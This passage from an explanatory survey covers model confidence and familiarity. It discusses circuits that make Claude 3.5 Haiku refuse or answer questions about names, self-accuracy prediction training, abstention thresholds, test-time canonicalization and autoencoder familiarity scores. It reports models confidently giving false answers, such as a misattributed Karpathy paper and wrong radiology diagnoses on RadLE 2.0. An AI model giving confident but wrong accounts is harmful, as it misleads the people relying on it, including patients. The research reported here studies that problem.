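Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right. They excluded refusals and compared the chat model Gemma 2B's activations just before right and wrong answers. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This suggests the model represents more than the familiarity of a name. But wrong answers are probably more common for obscure subjects, so the latent may partly reflect recognition. Applying the two-by-two test used for image classifiers would require comparing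 right and wrong answers about equally familiar subjects.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Researchers used attribution graphs to trace a more complete circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic. These graphs map how a model's internal features strengthen or suppress one another on a particular prompt. Like the latents, the features come from many layers. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology and a claim that it could find no definitive record of him.

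The refusal starts with the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, which activate a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question. The name "Michael Batkin" then activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. The word "sport" also activates features that favour naming a sport, but the push towards refusal is stronger.

A question about Michael Jordan activates the same sport features, along with features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups, so the model answers "Basketball" instead of refusing.

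The researchers tested the circuit by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

The same circuit helps explain a false answer the model gave without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough led the model to refuse. It also refused the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher whose name didn't activate the known-answer features.

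| Question | Is the name familiar to the model? | Does the model know the answer? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | Right answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | No | Wrong paper |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | Refusal |

If a model knows the answers to most questions about familiar names, answering whenever a name is familiar is a reasonable rule. The rule fails in the Karpathy case because the model recognises the name but doesn't have the answer. The features labelled "known answer" were active there too, so although they usually indicate that the model has the answer, they don't guarantee it.

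The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers left open whether the model has any deeper knowledge of its own limits or simply guesses from the name what it is likely to know.

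### Refusal is not always the default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model that attempts an answer unless something triggers a refusal. All 147 refusals in the study concerned matters after the model's training data ends, so the trigger appears to be a cue about dates. Using a sparse autoencoder, the study found latents for the style of a refusal, including one that produced its opening word, but none that marked invented answers. The paper suggests that the model's usual process produces an invented answer when the fact is missing. On this account, the model doesn't need a familiar name to attempt an answer.

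The study contrasts this with Gemma 2, which it treats as refusing by default. But the experiments by Ferrando and colleagues are compatible with a model that either refuses or answers by default. Their unknown-name latent could trigger a refusal in a model that otherwise answers, which would also explain why strengthening the known-name latent had so little effect. The evidence for refusal by default is clearer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the format of the conversation directly activates its "can't answer" features.

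Whether a model answers or declines by default probably depends on its later training, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* suggests. One failed search for latents in a small model doesn't rule out a signal that the model is inventing an answer, since another autoencoder might find one. But a model that declines to answer only after a date cue can invent facts about obscure names as easily as about famous ones.

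### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested whether training could make models better able to predict which questions they can answer correctly. They used ten open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, all small enough to train on a single graphics processor. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a new collection of arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87. Two of these collections had both four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets.

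The models had to predict their accuracy before answering and without writing out any reasoning. The order matters because a model that has already answered might check its answer instead of judging whether it knows the fact. The target was the probability the original model gave the correct option. In the invented table of four cases, the targets would be 0.97, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.25.

Yax and colleagues added a small set of adjustable weights to each model, along with a probe that converts the final layer's output into a number between 0 and 1. They trained these to minimise the squared difference between that number and the target. After training, the adjusted model could no longer answer questions, so in effect one copy of the model learned to predict how well another would answer them. The team trained each model five times on each dataset.

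They held out whole topics for testing, about 10% of each collection. These were philosophy, history and computer science in MMLU-Pro, and physiology, ophthalmology and skin in MedMCQA. In arithmetic, they held out multiplication by a single digit, which is similar to the harder multiplications and simple additions in the training set. They chose topics on which the models' accuracy was similar to their accuracy on the training questions, so that a difference in difficulty couldn't explain the results.

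Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04 on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The comparison is uneven because the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from a trained probe. Correlation, like AUROC, doesn't test calibration.

The trained confidence tracked answer concentration more closely in medicine and accuracy more closely in arithmetic. For Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out medical topics, its correlation was 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. The confidence was high for many questions that the model reliably got wrong, and it never fell below 25%, chance level with four options. A prediction based on concentration would show this pattern, because concentration is high whenever the model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong. On four-option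 arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration.

Arithmetic might be easier to judge, so Yax and colleagues also tested every trained model on all five datasets. The table gives confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with concentration, so a positive number means confidence followed accuracy more closely than concentration. The last column comes from a second set of models, trained with the probe halfway through the network.

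| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Confidence followed accuracy only when the training and test questions were both arithmetic. In models trained on the other subjects, confidence followed concentration even on arithmetic questions, so testing on arithmetic alone doesn't explain the difference.

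The final layer's output determines the option probabilities, so a probe there might simply read off how concentrated they are. The middle probe was a control for this. With it, confidence still followed concentration, though confidence's average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared, which suggests that this kind of prediction depends on information from later layers.

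Yax and colleagues also compared individual questions. They measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. As the distance grew, confidence matched concentration better and accuracy worse, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was only 0.07 with the middle probe, where the arithmetic advantage was missing, so arithmetic questions probably account for much of the original relationship.

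Early in training, confidence began to follow concentration. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, it later followed accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions but not for the held-out topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions without learning a general way to detect their own mistakes. Yax and colleagues compare this to an observer who learns someone's taste in films but learns little about their taste in food. They see concentration as a more general signal that a model can use on any question.

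This fits Li and Hoiem's result for image classifiers, in which a novelty score improved the predicted probabilities for unfamiliar images only after being fitted on labelled examples of such images. A language model can likewise learn its actual success rate on a type of question from marked answers. Without marked answers, it has to rely on how concentrated its answers are, and they can be concentrated on a wrong answer.

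Yax and colleagues doubt that a model can detect such mistakes on its own, because it can learn a false claim from its training texts as firmly as a true one. They point out that people may have the same limit. In a 2021 study of visual judgements, Caziot and Mamassian found that people's confidence was more closely related to the consistency of their choices than to their accuracy. The language-model experiment tested only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so larger models that reason first may do better.

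### Answer concentration is not familiarity

How familiar a model is with a subject is often related to how much probability it puts on a single answer. If the training texts repeatedly link a subject to one fact, the model should recognise the subject and give most of its probability to that fact. For an obscure subject, the probability is more likely to spread over several guesses.

A model can be familiar with a subject without concentrating its probability on one answer, and vice versa. Problems like 48,213 × 87 have a familiar form, yet a model may spread its probability over several products. A person's name may suggest a nationality so strongly that the model puts most of its probability on one answer, even though it has never encountered the person. In a multiple-choice question, replacing three plausible wrong answers with absurd ones will probably increase concentration without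 making the subject more familiar.

Concentration, like the softmax entropy of an image classifier, leaves out the overall strength of the response. The known-name latent is more like feature strength, because it responds to the subject before the model has compared any answers.

Yax and colleagues measured how similar the test questions were to the fine-tuning questions. They did not measure how often each subject appeared in the models' much larger pretraining data. A history question can be very different from the fine-tuning questions but concern a very famous event. The results therefore show which signal confidence follows on new types of question, but not how much of that signal comes from recognising the subject. Measuring known-name latents and answer concentration on the same questions could settle this.

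### Stated confidence in newer models

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example of familiar material shaping a much larger model's answers. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text and asked which dataset each network had learned from. The model named CIFAR-10 for two networks trained on it, with stated confidences of 90% and 92%, but it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food.

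Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, which left its accuracy unchanged. Claude still named CIFAR-10, but its stated confidence fell from 90% to 72%. When he shuffled the weights so that the network performed no better than chance, Claude's best guess was CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Its confidence fell as the weights looked less like those of a standard CIFAR-10 network. A careful estimator would also lower its confidence in these cases, because the usual order of the outputs is evidence about the dataset. Ahmed ran each control only once, so some of the change may be due to chance.

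RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from Ashoka University in India, examines stated confidence on a more practical task, diagnosing 200 radiology cases. Models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and can also answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses as many if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the results for 16 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 out of a possible 2,000, and radiologists scored 988.7.

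A fully confident answer earns 10 points, the maximum per case, if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, so overconfidence can greatly reduce a model's score. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 110 right. It scores 10 × (110 − 90) = 200. Another answers only 100 cases, also with full confidence, and gets 90 right. It scores 10 × (90 − 10) = 800, although it made fewer correct diagnoses.

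In the test, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy but not the highest score, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a human. Several leading commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. According to the research team, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

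Models' diagnostic accuracy has improved quickly. On the first version of the test, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified ones (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). A few months earlier, the best model had scored about 30%. But the confident mistakes on RadLE 2.0 show that a model's stated confidence is not yet a safe guide to when it is wrong.

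The total score doesn't directly measure calibration, though. If the gains and losses shrink equally at lower confidence levels, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximises its expected score by reporting full confidence. The score then mainly rewards distinguishing answers that are probably right from those that are probably wrong. It also doesn't show why the models were overconfident. They may have recognised a common pattern in an image and given the diagnosis that usually goes with it, or training may have taught them to sound confident about everything. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare equally difficult cases that differ in how closely they resemble common textbook examples.

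## How is confidence used to choose inputs that a model handles well?

The radiology test rewarded models for leaving some cases to a human. Declining to answer some inputs is called abstention, and a system usually decides when to abstain by comparing its confidence on each input with a threshold. This use of confidence ranks different inputs against each other. In canonicalization, a system uses confidence to rank versions of the same input and choose one, for example by rotating a photograph until the model scores it as typical as possible.

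### Answering only the confident cases

Two numbers describe a system that abstains:

coverage = answered inputs / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers / answered inputs

The table shows ten invented inputs to a digit classifier. Three are digits made of neon tubing, a style absent from the classifier's training data. The familiarity score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 for the most familiar input.

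| Input | Answer | Softmax confidence | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 7 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Clear 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 9 |
| Clear 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 8 |
| Neon 1 | 7 (wrong) | 0.95 | 1 |
| Neon 7 | 7 | 0.91 | 2 |
| Slanted 7 | 7 | 0.88 | 6 |
| Neon 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Digit between 1 and 7, meant as a 1 | 7 (wrong) | 0.70 | 7 |
| Smudged 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Digit between 1 and 7, meant as a 7 | 1 (wrong) | 0.52 | 5 |

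If the system answers everything, its coverage is 1 and its selective risk is 0.30. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, it answers seven inputs and gets one wrong, so coverage is 0.7 and selective risk is 0.14. Raising the threshold to 0.90 lowers coverage to 0.5 and increases risk to 0.20, because the system drops two right answers but keeps its wrong answer on the neon 1. Only a threshold of 0.96 removes every mistake, and it reduces coverage to 0.3.

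These confidences average 0.83, but only 70% of the answers are right, so they are badly calibrated. Abstention still helps because it depends on the order of the scores. Pavlovic's classifier that always answers "cat" can be perfectly calibrated, but it gives every picture the same score, so a threshold accepts either all of them or none.

Calibration does matter when someone wants to calculate the threshold from the penalty for a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If p is the probability of being right, the average reward for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 0.8. On the ten inputs, a threshold of 0.8 gives six right answers and one wrong one, scoring 2. The threshold of 0.96 scores 3 from only three answers, because the network is overconfident and is right less than 80% of the time when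 its confidence is 0.8. An engineer can avoid the problem by trying different thresholds on labelled held-out data.

A threshold chosen that way may fail when the mix of inputs changes. At 0.75, the system answers four handwritten digits correctly and gets one of the three neon digits wrong. If nearly all later inputs were neon, selective risk at the same threshold would rise from 0.14 towards 0.33.

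### Are good novelty scores also good error scores?

The familiarity score in the example detects neon perfectly, but it is worse than softmax confidence at detecting mistakes.

| Score | AUROC, handwritten above neon | AUROC, right above wrong | Selective risk at a coverage of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Familiarity | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

A familiarity threshold rejects the neon 1, but it also rejects two neon digits that the network classifies correctly, and it accepts both ambiguous digits. Confidence and familiarity miss different mistakes, so requiring both to be high can help. A system that answers only when confidence is at least 0.75 and familiarity is at least 4 answers four inputs, all correctly. No threshold on confidence alone gives four answers without a mistake.

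Mucsányi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did not track human disagreement about labels, so it would miss mistakes caused by ambiguity. Many of the modern detectors tested in *ImageNet-OOD* had no practical benefit for predicting errors. Softmax confidence is therefore a sensible default for abstention when most inputs have a correct label on the network's list. When many inputs belong to novel classes, a good novelty score is also a good error score for those inputs, because any label the network gives them is wrong.

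### Choosing a version of an input

Instead of rejecting an image that it finds unfamiliar, a system can look for a version of it that the classifier handles better. Canonicalization does this in four steps:

1. Generate transformed versions of the input, such as copies rotated by different angles.
2. Give each version a score S for how unusual it looks, with lower values for more typical versions.
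3. Keep the version with the lowest score.
4. Classify that version.

In symbols, the chosen transformation is

t* = the t in T that minimises S(t(x))

where T is the set of transformations allowed and t(x) is the transformed input. The classifier then receives t*(x).

This method is attractive because the classifier needs no retraining. If T contains every rotation and rotation loses no part of the picture, a photograph and its upside-down copy have the same set of rotated versions. As long as no two versions tie, an exhaustive search would choose the same version for both, so the classifier would give both the same answer. This property, called invariance, doesn't guarantee that the shared answer is correct.

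### Which score finds the right version?

A search can rely on the classifier's energy alone, which is computed from its logits. Schmidt and Stober (2024) started from this score in *Tilt your Head* but found that it was not reliably lowest when the image was in its normal position. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST became more confident when clothing images were turned by 90 degrees, apparently because its detectors for horizontal edges responded strongly. Confidence also rose when an image was enlarged or shrunk so much that little of the object remained.

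Their remedy has three parts. They average the energy over several runs in which random units of the network are switched off, smooth it over neighbouring transformations, and then measure how sharply confidence peaks:

peak = 2 × C(this version) − C(one step back) − C(one step forward)

C is the smoothed negative energy, so a higher C means a stronger response. A version with C = 8 between two neighbours with C = 5 has a peak of 6. A version with C = 9 whose neighbours also have C = 9 has a peak of 0, even though its response is stronger.

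The search tries 17 rotations and keeps a few of the best, with at most one for each predicted label. It then tries 17 sizes for each of those, and finally 17 degrees of slant. On randomly rotated, resized and slanted images, accuracy rose from 50% to 89% for MNIST digits, from 26% to 38% for Fashion-MNIST and from 32% to 66% for traffic signs. Schmidt and Stober also used SI-Score, a collection of ImageNet objects pasted onto new backgrounds. On its rotated objects, a ConvNeXt network's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 54.7%.

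Large models trained on internet images offer another source of scores. People usually take photographs upright and in good light, so these models should have learned what a normal photograph looks like. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, combined the energies of two such models. CLIP compares images with text, and its energy is

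CLIP energy = α × (average logit) − β × (largest logit)

where α and β are positive constants. This energy is low when one label fits the image much better than most others. The other energy comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise. The method adds noise to an image and measures how badly the generator predicts it, on the assumption that it does better on typical images. In a test of whether the search found the right rotation, CLIP alone succeeded 68.9% of the time, Stable Diffusion alone 82.7% and the combination 89.5%.

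For rotation, Singhal and colleagues tried eight angles. Colour and contrast vary continuously, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to choose which version to try next. It typically needs 50 to 100 trials. CLIP's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points on average for images with shifted colours and by 4.1 for images with altered contrast. In another experiment, a generator built a 3D model of each object from a single picture and rendered it from 60 viewpoints. Accuracy on the hardest original viewpoints rose from 12% to 62%.

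*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any score for detecting unfamiliar inputs could guide the search. It compared about twenty scores and nine search methods on handwriting, sketches and 3D shapes. The best scores measured how far a version's features were from those of the nearest training examples or from the average of a class. Scores based on logits, including energy, did worse.

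The clearest comparison used a ResNet-50 on the rotated objects of SI-Score, with 17 evenly spaced rotations to choose from. Without this choice, the network classified 48.0% of the images correctly. Choosing the rotation with the lowest energy gave 48.3%, while choosing by distance to the nearest training examples of the predicted class gave 60.7%. One likely reason is that a distance score penalises odd combinations of features, while energy does not. However, the distance score also requires stored features from many training images.

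When Lindner and colleagues tuned the scores to separate ordinary images from transformed ones, the resulting settings were not the best for canonicalization. Detecting transformed images requires scores that can be compared across different images, such as a 3 and an 8. Canonicalization only compares versions of the same image, but the right version must get the lowest score.

For transformations with several parameters, they recommend trying random combinations and then improving the best ones in small steps. They limited computation to the equivalent of 60 classifier runs per image.

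### The cost to ordinary inputs

A search that always transforms its input can spoil an image that needed no change. Singhal and colleagues measured this on ImageNet. The rotated images were turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees. The table's last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of inputs would have to come from the rotated group for the search to raise overall accuracy.

| Classifier | Upright images, without and with search | Rotated images, without and with search | Break-even share |
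|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3%, 64.4% | 49.0%, 62.4% | 40% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4%, 72.7% | 58.8%, 71.2% | 35% |
| CLIP | 77.1%, 75.2% | 67.0%, 73.9% | 22% |

For ResNet-50, the search lowers accuracy by 8.9 points on upright images and raises it by 13.4 points on rotated ones. It therefore lowers overall accuracy unless at least about 40% of the inputs are rotated, far more than in most photo collections.

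Lindner and colleagues found the same kind of loss on their other datasets. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, their search reached 64.4% on ordinary images and 56.1% on transformed ones. A network trained on transformed images reached 83.2% and 82.1%. Retraining is much better than searching when it is possible and the transformations are known in advance.

To protect ordinary inputs, they added two gates:

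- The selection gate starts a search only if the original image's score is above a threshold τ, meaning that it looks unfamiliar.
- The acceptance gate uses the new version only if its score is lower than the original's.

They chose τ on held-out images transformed in the same way as the test images. The gates preserved most of the accuracy on ordinary images and much of the gain on transformed ones. The gain was smaller than with a search on every input because the gates classified some transformed images as familiar. Requiring the new score to be lower by a fixed margin improved the balance for sketches and was necessary for SI-Score. SI-Score's pasted backgrounds make its images easy to flag as unfamiliar, so the gate may work less well on real photographs.

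For EMNIST, Lindner and colleagues also used the familiarity score to choose whether to send an image to the original classifier or to one trained on transformed images. This outperformed gated canonicalization with a score trained for the purpose, so when a second classifier is available, choosing between classifiers can work better than choosing between versions of the image.

Gating also saves computation. Singhal and colleagues estimate that scoring eight rotations with both CLIP and five steps of Stable Diffusion takes about 56 times as much computation as running CLIP once. Their 3D viewpoint search took 13.3 seconds per image. They suggest searching only when necessary. In a preliminary test, they detected whether an image was upright with 95% accuracy by comparing its energy with the energies of copies rotated 90 degrees in each direction.

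### A 6 that turns into a 9

A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Suppose a search tries four rotations of an upright 6 and gets these results.

| Rotation | Answer | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0.93 | −8.1 |
| 90° | 2 | 0.45 | −3.0 |
| 180° | 9 | 0.98 | −9.2 |
| 270° | 5 | 0.40 | −2.8 |

The search picks the version with the lowest energy, and the network classifies it as a 9 with a confidence of 0.98. Without the search, the network would have correctly answered 6. The score is still working properly, because the turned image may be a more typical 9 than the original was a 6. The search finds the most familiar version, which isn't necessarily the correct one.

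A better score may help tell 6s from 9s if the writer draws them differently, for example with a straighter stem on the 9s. But if a 6 is an exact upside-down copy of a 9, the two images have the same set of rotated versions, so any classifier that ignores rotation must give both the same answer and get one wrong. Only their original orientation distinguishes them, and the search discards it by treating all rotations as equally likely. Schmidt and Stober removed the 9s from their MNIST experiments for this reason, so their gain from 50% to 89% excludes the hardest case.

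Colour correction is a milder example. Singhal and colleagues tested their method on restoring neutral colours in photographs, and its median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 for a specialised method. Their method's error was larger because it selects typical lighting rather than neutral lighting.

### Why more candidates can make it worse

Every extra version is another chance for a wrong one to get the best score. Suppose that the correct version is among the candidates and that each of n wrong versions has a probability q of beating it, independently of the others. Then

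P(a wrong version wins) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.02, this risk is 15% for 8 wrong versions and 70% for 60. In practice it grows more slowly because the versions are not independent. For example, a digit turned by 40 degrees gets much the same score as one turned by 41. Trying more angles within a narrow range therefore mostly adds near-copies, while adding new kinds of transformation, or allowing more extreme ones, adds images that may resemble something else.

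Moving an image around adds many such chances. On SI-Score's displaced objects, the search by Schmidt and Stober lowered a vision transformer's accuracy from 33.3% to 29.7%. One image showed a slice of pizza on a lakeside background. The leading candidate was classified as "lakeside" from the start, and further search only strengthened that prediction. A second candidate began as "pizza" but became "drilling platform" in the next round. Because the search could shift and enlarge the picture, it could focus on whatever part the network recognised best. In Schmidt and Stober's tests on digits, keeping more than about three candidates or trying more than about 16 values per step brought no further gain.

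Lindner and colleagues found that a search method that reached lower scores could give less accurate answers. On one of the handwriting datasets, a search over evenly spaced values reached a score 22% of the way from the lowest found to the highest, and the classifier was right on 83% of the images. Plain random search got down to only 46% on the same scale, yet accuracy was 87%. They also found that limiting the search to smaller changes in size and slant could work better than using a range wide enough to undo the original transformation exactly.

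However, trying more candidates can also turn up a correct version that a small search would miss. In most of the tests by Lindner and colleagues, random search did well once it tried enough candidates. The benefit depends on whether the extra versions are more likely to include the right one or a convincing wrong one.

### Checking the chosen version

The most direct protection is to allow only plausible transformations. If a scanner never turns a page by more than 20 degrees, limiting the search to that range prevents it from turning the 6 into a 9. A selection gate also protects the upright 6, because its energy of −8.1 is already low for a digit. But an upside-down 9 looks like a familiar 6, so the gate doesn't rotate it and the network classifies it as a 6.

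Another check is agreement, the share of versions that receive the same label. With eight rotations, the network might label a 0 as "0" every time, but label the 6 as "6" three times, "9" three times and something else twice. An even split between two labels is a good reason to abstain. Agreement measures confidence without depending on how strongly the network responds to any single version.

Agreement between versions has limits as a check, though. A network that is sensitive to rotation gives unreliable labels at most angles, so a search may have found the right version even when few others get the same label. Counting only the versions with good scores would reduce this problem. Schmidt and Stober tried choosing between their two leading candidates by how often each label appeared during the search, and found only a minor advantage over choosing by confidence. Versions can also share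 the same wrong label. If the network has recognised the lake instead of the pizza, turning the picture slightly will probably not change that.

Averaging the predictions of several versions is a less strict form of the same check. On SI-Score's rotated objects, averaging over 16 rotations gave a vision transformer an accuracy of 49.5%, slightly more than the 49.0% from Schmidt and Stober's search. ResNet-50 reached 54.9%, which was better than choosing by energy but worse than choosing by distance. Averaging every version includes many poor ones, and Singhal and colleagues got better results by averaging only the best-scoring versions. In their 3D experiment, average accuracy rose from 79.5% with the single best viewpoint to 84.5% with the ten best, and from 61.6% to 71.3% for the hardest original viewpoints.

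Combining a search with abstention also requires a new threshold. Choosing the version with the strongest response tends to raise confidence whether or not the answer improves, as it did for the 6. A confidence of 0.98 that is the highest of 60 attempts is weaker evidence than the same confidence on an untouched image, so the threshold has to be set on labelled images that have gone through the same search.

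### Searching during training

Canonicalization can also make a system unstable. Suppose two versions of an image have almost the same score, and the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. A tiny change to the image can reverse the order of the scores, making the output jump from 0.9 to 0.2.

Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, avoid this by letting the classifier's own output choose the version, separately for each class. The network has one output per class, fₖ, which estimates whether the input belongs to class k. The output used for the decision is the highest value over all transformations:

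Fₖ(x) = max over t of fₖ(t(x))

The method measures how much like a horse the image can be made to look, does the same for every other class, and picks the class with the highest value.

Lin and Levie prove that Fₖ is continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes Fₖ only slightly. The proof requires the input change to have a small effect on fₖ for all transformations at once. If each version's output changes by at most 0.02, the maximum also changes by at most 0.02, even if a different version now has the highest output. For example, if the top two outputs are 0.80 and 0.79, the two versions may swap places, but the maximum stays between 0.78 and 0.82. The final label can still change when two classes are nearly tied. Continuity also does not make the label correct, since the 6 would still have a high value for both "6" and "9".

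Training may reduce that problem, because the network is trained with the same search. If some rotation of a training 6 gives a high value for "9", the training loss penalises it, which encourages the network to learn what distinguishes the two digits. Methods that search only at test time don't correct the classifier in this way. The correction can't help when a 6 is an exact rotated copy of a 9.

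Lin and Levie tested the method on randomly rotated shapes from ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D shapes in 40 categories. The network was also trained on randomly rotated shapes, so no orientation was more typical than another, and there was no separate group of upright inputs on which it could lose accuracy.

| Method | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 74.7% | 88.6% |
| Architecture that ignores rotation by design | 77.2% | 90.2% |
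| Learned canonicalization that depends only on the input | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Adaptive canonicalization | 81.1% | 91.6% |

The gain over ordinary canonicalization was 1.4 points for PointNet and 1.6 for DGCNN, two standard networks for 3D shapes. The continuity proof assumes that the search finds the true maximum, but the experiments approximate it by trying a sample of rotations and refining the best one.

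## How are reconstructions scored and chosen by familiarity?

A reconstruction is a new image, rather than a transformed copy like those canonicalization chooses among. A second network generates it from a compressed description of the original, so it may lose or add details. Some researchers compare a single reconstruction with the original and treat a large difference as a sign of unfamiliarity. Others generate several reconstructions and use the classifier's response to help choose among them.

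### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, usually the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. The code is too short to represent every possible image, so the autoencoder learns to represent the kind it sees in training. After training on digits, it should rebuild a 7 well and a shoe badly.

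Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, based a confidence score on this error. He used denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove noise that researchers add to the training images. Earlier work had shown that, for small amounts of noise,

r(x) − x ∝ ∂ log p(x) / ∂x

where r(x) is the reconstruction of input x and p(x) measures how common such inputs are in the training data. The reconstruction moves an input towards more common ones, and it moves further where the logarithm of p(x) rises more steeply. Suppose that inputs are single numbers on a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise has a variance of 0.1. The best denoiser divides every input by 1.1. It leaves 0 where it is, moves 1 by 0.09 and moves 4 by 0.36, so the error grows as inputs get rarer.

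The error can also be small where training data are scarce. If the data form two equal clusters around −3 and 3, then by symmetry the best denoiser leaves 0 unchanged, although hardly any training inputs lie near it. Spigler therefore added a factor that lowers the score where the data density p(x) has a local minimum rather than a maximum. He then multiplied the classifier's outputs by the combined score.

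To test the method, he trained a small generator to produce meaningless images that a classifier would accept as a chosen class. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the generator fooled an ordinary MNIST network in all 200 attempts and the network with the reconstruction score in none. Adding the score reduced the share of real digits that the network both classified correctly and accepted only from 99.2% to 98.1%. On Fashion-MNIST the score also blocked every attempt, but the share for real images fell from 90.9% to 77.8%.

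The generator targeted the classifier's original outputs, not the multiplied ones, so the test does not show how well the score would resist a direct attack. Spigler also notes that he did not design the score as a probability.

### From a reconstruction to a probability

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, tried to turn reconstruction error into an estimate of the chance that an answer is right, which they call competency. Their argument starts from the fact that a right answer can occur on a familiar input or on an unfamiliar one:

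P(right) = P(right and familiar) + P(right and unfamiliar)

The last term cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

P(right) ≥ P(right, given familiar) × P(familiar)

An image's score is the classifier's softmax confidence multiplied by the probability that the image is familiar. The confidence applies only if the image is familiar, because a classifier only learns about inputs like its training data. If the confidence is 0.95 and the probability that the image is familiar is 0.20, the score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

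The missing term is zero for a novel class, but it can be large for a known object with an unusual appearance. If the network is right on 70% of such inputs, the chance of a right answer in this example is 0.19 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.75. The score of 0.19 is still a valid lower bound on that chance, but it is far too low as an estimate.

The second factor comes from an autoencoder whose encoder has the same architecture as the classifier. Pohland and Tomlin run it on held-out familiar images and record the average loss μ and the standard deviation σ for each class. For a new image with loss ℓ, they estimate

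P(familiar, given class c) = 1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ) / σ − z)

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a, and z is an adjustable constant. They average the result over the classes, weighted by the softmax probabilities, and multiply it by the softmax confidence.

Suppose every class has μ = 0.020 and σ = 0.005, and z = 1.15. An ordinary image with a loss of 0.020 gets a familiarity of almost exactly 1. An image with a loss of 0.050 gives (0.050 − 0.040) / 0.005 − 1.15 = 0.85. The area under a standard normal curve above 0.85 is 0.198, so the image's familiarity is about 0.20, as in the example. Familiarity falls to one half when the loss is 2μ + zσ, or about 0.046, which is more than twice the usual loss.

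The formula measures how often familiar images would have a loss above ℓ, after an allowance of μ + zσ. This is not quite the probability that the image is familiar, because that also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. An image with a given loss is more likely to be familiar if one input in a thousand is unfamiliar than if half are, but the formula gives it the same score in both cases.

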